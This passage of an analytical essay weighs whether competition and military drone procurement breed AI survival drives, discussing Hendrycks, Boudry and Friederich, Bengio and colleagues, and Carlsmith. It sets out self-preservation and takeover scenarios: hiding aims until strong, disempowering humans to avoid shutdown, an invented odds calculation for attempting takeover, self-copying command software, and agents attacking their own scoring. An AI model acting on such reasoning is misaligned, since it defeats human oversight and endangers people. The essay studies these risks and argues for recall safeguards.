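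Biologists express the condition for this kind of sacrifice as Hamilton's rule:

*r* × *b* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring an animal loses by the sacrifice, *b* is the number a relative gains, and *r* measures how closely the two are related. *c* is small for a worker that would hardly ever reproduce. Two exact copies of a program have an *r* of 1, so under natural selection a readiness to die for other copies would spread whenever they gained more than the dying copy lost.

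An army that reorders the drone designs that worked best has an effect similar to selective breeding. In a hypothetical example, a bold design always dives at its target, while a cautious one turns back if someone shoots at it.

| | Bold design | Cautious design |
|---|---|---|
| Hits its target | 60% of flights | 30% of flights |
| Is lost without a hit | 40% | 10% |
| Comes home to fly again | 0% | 60% |
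| Hits per 100 drones on their first flight | 60 | 30 |
| Hits per 100 drones over all their flights | 60 | 75 |

Suppose the army starts with equal numbers of bold and cautious drones and divides each new order according to the hits each design has scored. If it counts only hits from first flights, the bold design makes up 89 percent of the fourth order, although no bold drone has returned. If it waits until every drone has been used up before counting, the cautious design's share grows slowly, reaching 90 percent by the eleventh order.

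So selection can produce drones that sacrifice themselves or drones that protect themselves, depending on what the buyer counts as success. Lockheed Martin's engineers favoured self-protection by selecting for wins in simulated dogfights. Suicidal units are poor evidence about whether the system they belong to protects itself. A beehive defends itself fiercely, which it can do partly because its workers are expendable.

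### Hendrycks's argument

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the best-known argument that selection will make AI dangerous. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, thinks that competition between companies and between armed forces will act on AI as natural selection acts on animals, and that the most influential systems will end up selfish. He calls a system selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it.

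Hendrycks relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes or even reproduction. Hendrycks illustrates this with web browsers, which companies modify, imitate and abandon according to how many people use them. He concludes that AI meets all three conditions, because AI systems differ from one another, developers base new ones on old ones, and customers copy the successful ones.

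Hendrycks compares an AI system that is easy to deactivate with one so closely tied into daily work that switching it off would be a nuisance. People are more likely to switch off the first, so the second is more likely to last and serve as a model for later systems. He adds that an AI with weak rules has more options than one with strict rules. A system told "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything a law-abiding system can, and occasionally something profitable that a law-abiding system can't. He also points out that software could go through many generations in the time humans take for one.

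The comparison applies better to an army's command software than to its drones. Suppose an army has two command systems. One only assigns targets and can be replaced in an afternoon. The other also handles maps, radio channels and fuel deliveries. A few years later, the army has replaced the first system twice but kept the second, because nobody wanted to rebuild the fuel delivery system during a war. The second system lasted because it was harder to switch off, even though neither system tried to survive.

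This is a plausible way to end up with a controller that people can't easily turn off. It isn't yet a survival drive, because the controller is hard to replace as a result of how the army is organized, just as a robot is tough as a result of its hardware. Hendrycks's own history of browsers also includes an entrenched product that people did get rid of. Internet Explorer benefited from Microsoft's monopoly, but users left as it became slow and insecure, and Microsoft issued its last version in 2022.

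Hendrycks discusses sterile worker insects because they seem to show that evolution can produce altruism. He replies that such altruism depends mostly on kinship, and that AI systems would favour one another over people because they would be much more closely related to one another. He is arguing against the hope that selection would make AI kind to humans, but his argument also implies that a selfish AI could be made up of units that readily sacrifice themselves. The units' readiness to die is therefore not evidence of whether the whole AI is safe.

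### Domesticated software

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Simon Friederich, a philosopher at the University of Groningen, say that selection need not make AI selfish. They accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Many breeds have become meek and obedient because people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. They argue that Hendrycks starts with a definition of natural selection that includes breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection in the wild.

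They think the important thing is who controls reproduction. People decide which AI systems to develop, release and copy, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other language models in the wild. They consider AI domesticated as long as people make these decisions. Developers usually want helpful and obedient products, so they would tend to drop a system that showed signs of selfishness.

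In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, reaches a similar conclusion from how living things work. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself or it dies, and evolution has given it inner signals that warn it of threats to its survival. An animal that spits out a bitter berry doesn't have to be poisoned to learn that the berry is dangerous. Heylighen argues that a language model has no survival drive of this kind because it produces things for people and takes its goals from them.

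But engineers can add inner signals to a machine. PHANG-MAN's penalty for being in its opponent's sights served much the same purpose as the bitter taste. Its designers controlled its reproduction completely and still trained it to protect itself. Domestication therefore rules out a survival drive only if the breeders don't want one and notice when one appears by accident.

Hendrycks could answer that competition forces breeders to select for traits they would rather avoid. Boudry and Friederich reply that airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer. Passengers care about safety, regulators require it, and a disaster can put an airline out of business. They note that the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy.

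The aviation example applies poorly to weapons. An airline's customers are on board when something goes wrong, but many of the people a faulty weapon endangers have no say in buying it. Armies do want to avoid weapons that hit their own side, so they have some incentive to keep them under control. But Boudry and Friederich concede that if a military selects the most lethal systems, those systems are domesticated in their sense without being safe. They compare such systems to dogs bred for viciousness, which sometimes attack their owners.

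Another objection is that a clever AI might work out what its breeders want and hide its selfishness from them. Boudry and Friederich answer that this is circular, because an AI must already be selfish to have a reason to hide it. They are right that the objection doesn't explain how selection would make an AI selfish. But an AI could first acquire some drive for self-preservation from a long mission or from imitating human text, and breeders who saw only its outward behavior might then fail to select against that drive.

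### What war selects for

In war the enemy decides which drones fail, so a breeder who wants to win has to take those failures into account. Both sides in Ukraine jam radio links heavily, which is partly why two kinds of drone have spread. One trails a long optical fibre that lets its pilot keep steering and break off an attack. The other locks on to a target and flies the last stretch by itself, even if the radio link fails.

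Fibre-optic control and self-guidance both solve the problem of jamming, but only the fibre keeps a person in control until the end. An army that judged drones only by their hits would have no reason to prefer fibre. If self-guidance were cheaper or reached further, each new order would contain more drones that nobody could recall in their final approach. The army would become less able to recall its drones, even though it never chose drones that ignore orders and the drones had no drive to survive. It could prevent this by requiring that every design allow recall, however many targets the design hits.

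A more general version of this worry appears in the dispute over *Evolvable AI*, a paper that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published in April 2026. They think AI capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without that control.

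In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry responds to critics of his comparison between AI development and domestication. They say that farmers breed animals for traits such as milk or fur, which don't affect whether people can control them, whereas developers select AI for intelligence and so reduce the advantage that lets people stay in charge. Boudry answers that chess computers have far outstripped human players without becoming harder to control. This reply is as weak here as it was against Omohundro, because a command system that gets better at predicting its surroundings may also get better at predicting its operators.

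They also point out that when anyone can download and modify an AI, no single breeder is in charge. Boudry's better answer is that dogs and crops also had thousands of independent breeders, who bred them in many directions, so it isn't obvious why all the breeders of AI should converge on selfishness. Armies might converge more than dog owners do, because they face similar jammers and air defences. They would converge on effectiveness under attack, and whether that includes resistance to recall depends on the requirements they set.

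### The robot factory in the jungle

Hendrycks and his critics do agree that we should expect survival drives to appear if AI systems copied themselves without human supervision, varied, and competed for many generations over computers, money or energy. People would no longer be rewarding obedience, and a program that let people delete it would leave fewer copies than one that hid. After enough generations, most of the remaining programs would descend from those that hid. Boudry and Friederich call this going feral, the term for domestic animals that escape and breed on their own.

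The computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagined an army trying to breed the "ultimate soldier". His Robotic Park is a robot factory surrounded by ten thousand square miles of jungle and a guarded wall. Millions of robots fight inside for control of the factory, and the winners get to program its 3-D printers to make more robots like themselves. The army wants weapons it can send to war, and it gets them by rewarding robots for defeating anything that stands between them and the means of reproduction. The robots could easily treat the people outside the wall the same way.

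Even Robotic Park might not produce robots that each try to survive. A group with one well-guarded leader and a thousand suicidal fighters might capture the factory more often than a thousand cautious individuals, and the printers would then make more such groups. The park would reliably favour designs that keep getting printed.

Boudry and Friederich add that feral AI might not evolve blindly for long. A sufficiently intelligent system could redesign itself, and its aims would shape its descendants, rather than a contest for survival. That may or may not be safer, since nobody knows what those aims would be.

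Researchers also disagree about how bad an escape would be. Müller and his co-authors compare trying to wipe out feral AI to treating bacteria with antibiotics, because any measure that kills most of the population leaves the most resistant members to multiply. Boudry agrees that eradication would be very hard, but expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has run for decades without a catastrophe. That record is somewhat reassuring, although computer viruses can't plan. He still favours banning AI that replicates by itself. According to HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, Müller and his colleagues want human control over AI "reproduction" to be central, absolute and complete.

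Ordinary drone production is far from unsupervised copying, because a drone can't have another drone built and people run the factories. The program that commands the drones could copy itself without supervision much more easily, because it is software. An army that let this program install itself on new machines whenever the enemy destroyed old ones would remove one of the main barriers to AI takeover.

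### From a survival drive to a takeover

A machine that protects itself might only dodge missiles, but in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that a general AI agent with a strong goal of self-preservation is especially dangerous. Yoshua Bengio, the lead author, is one of the pioneers of modern AI. He and his colleagues mainly expect such a goal to arise because survival is useful for other goals, but they add that some people might build it in deliberately, for instance to make a machine seem more human.

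Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent that wants to preserve itself has to avoid being turned off, so it is never quite safe while people can do that. It could become safer by ending its dependence on people and then making sure they could never disable it, in the extreme case by killing them. An agent too weak to do this would have reason to behave well and hide its aims until it was strong enough. It might make a deal with people in the meantime, but the researchers expect the deal to last only as long as neither side could be sure of winning a conflict.

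The longer an agent wants to last, the more it could gain from a takeover, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that people will switch a system off. A drone on a 15-minute mission has about one chance in 700,000 of being switched off in flight, so it would gain almost nothing by plotting against its operators. A program that wants to exist in fifty years has only an 8 percent chance of lasting that long if it does nothing. If survival were its only goal and it would be destroyed after a failed attempt, it would do better to try a takeover whenever it put the chance of lasting success above 8 percent.

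If people plan to replace the program next month, its chance of lasting fifty years is close to zero, so even a desperate attempt looks better than waiting. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn that an agent that expects to be replaced by a new version might act against people even if it isn't confident of success.

The argument is stronger for a controller that runs for years than for the drones it sends out. Bengio and colleagues also suggest limiting how far ahead an AI can plan, what it knows and what it can do. Expendable drones often have such limits already, because they are cheap and their missions are short. Commanders have less reason to accept the same limits in the software that runs a whole campaign.

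The result also depends on the program caring only about existing. An agent that attached great weight to people's freedom would not attempt a takeover at 8 percent or at 80 percent. Thorstad argues that a slight error in an AI's values isn't enough to make it dangerous in this way. An AI that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea, for example, has no reason to disempower anyone. It would need to treat human disempowerment as far less bad than it is, or to value something else highly enough to outweigh it. He thinks nobody has given a good reason to expect errors that large. Valuing survival above everything else would be one such error, so a strong survival drive would be very worrying if it appeared.

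### Takeover without a survival drive

A takeover doesn't require the AI to value its own survival for its own sake. Thorstad sets out a leading version of the case for AI takeover, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which makes these claims about the period up to 2070:

1. People will be able to build powerful AI systems that plan and act, at a price they can afford.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
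3. It will be much harder to build such systems with the right goals than to build ones with the wrong goals that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems with the wrong goals will seek power over people in ways that have a large impact.
5. This will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

None of these claims refers to survival. The fourth could be true of a command system that was ordered to end all attacks across a border and concluded that it had to control both governments. The system could accept being deleted the day after it took control if it expected a copy or a successor to keep that control. Controlling humanity's future takes time, so something with the same goal would have to last, but it would not have to be any particular program or machine.

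AI agents can also do harm together without a survival drive. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined an unsanctioned attack that seemed aimed mainly at understanding how they were scored. The attack was very far from a takeover, but such a motive gives an agent a reason to break rules whether or not it cares about staying switched on.

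People might also hand over power without any AI seeking it. In a story by Hendrycks, managers check an AI's work carefully at first, stop checking after months without an error, and then give it vaguer tasks and more authority because their competitors are doing the same. The AI systems later become selfish, but they only need to be useful for people to start giving them power. Singer describes a similar outcome when he remarks that machines hardly need to plot if people can't do anything important without them.

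Expendable robots could make a takeover easier for a power-seeking controller. A general who wants to seize a capital needs soldiers, who can refuse, desert or lose their nerve. A drone with no goals of its own does none of these things, so an army that replaced most of its soldiers with such drones would remove many of the people who could refuse to take part. Bengio and colleagues note that an AI could run as many copies of itself as its computers allow, and perhaps control robots as well.

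The safest design therefore puts a shutdown mechanism on the drones as well as on the controller. If each drone carried the small separate program that checks recall codes, and the controller could not change it, operators could disarm the drones even when the controller did not obey an order to stop. Operators would still need to reach the drones by radio, and humans would have to control the codes.
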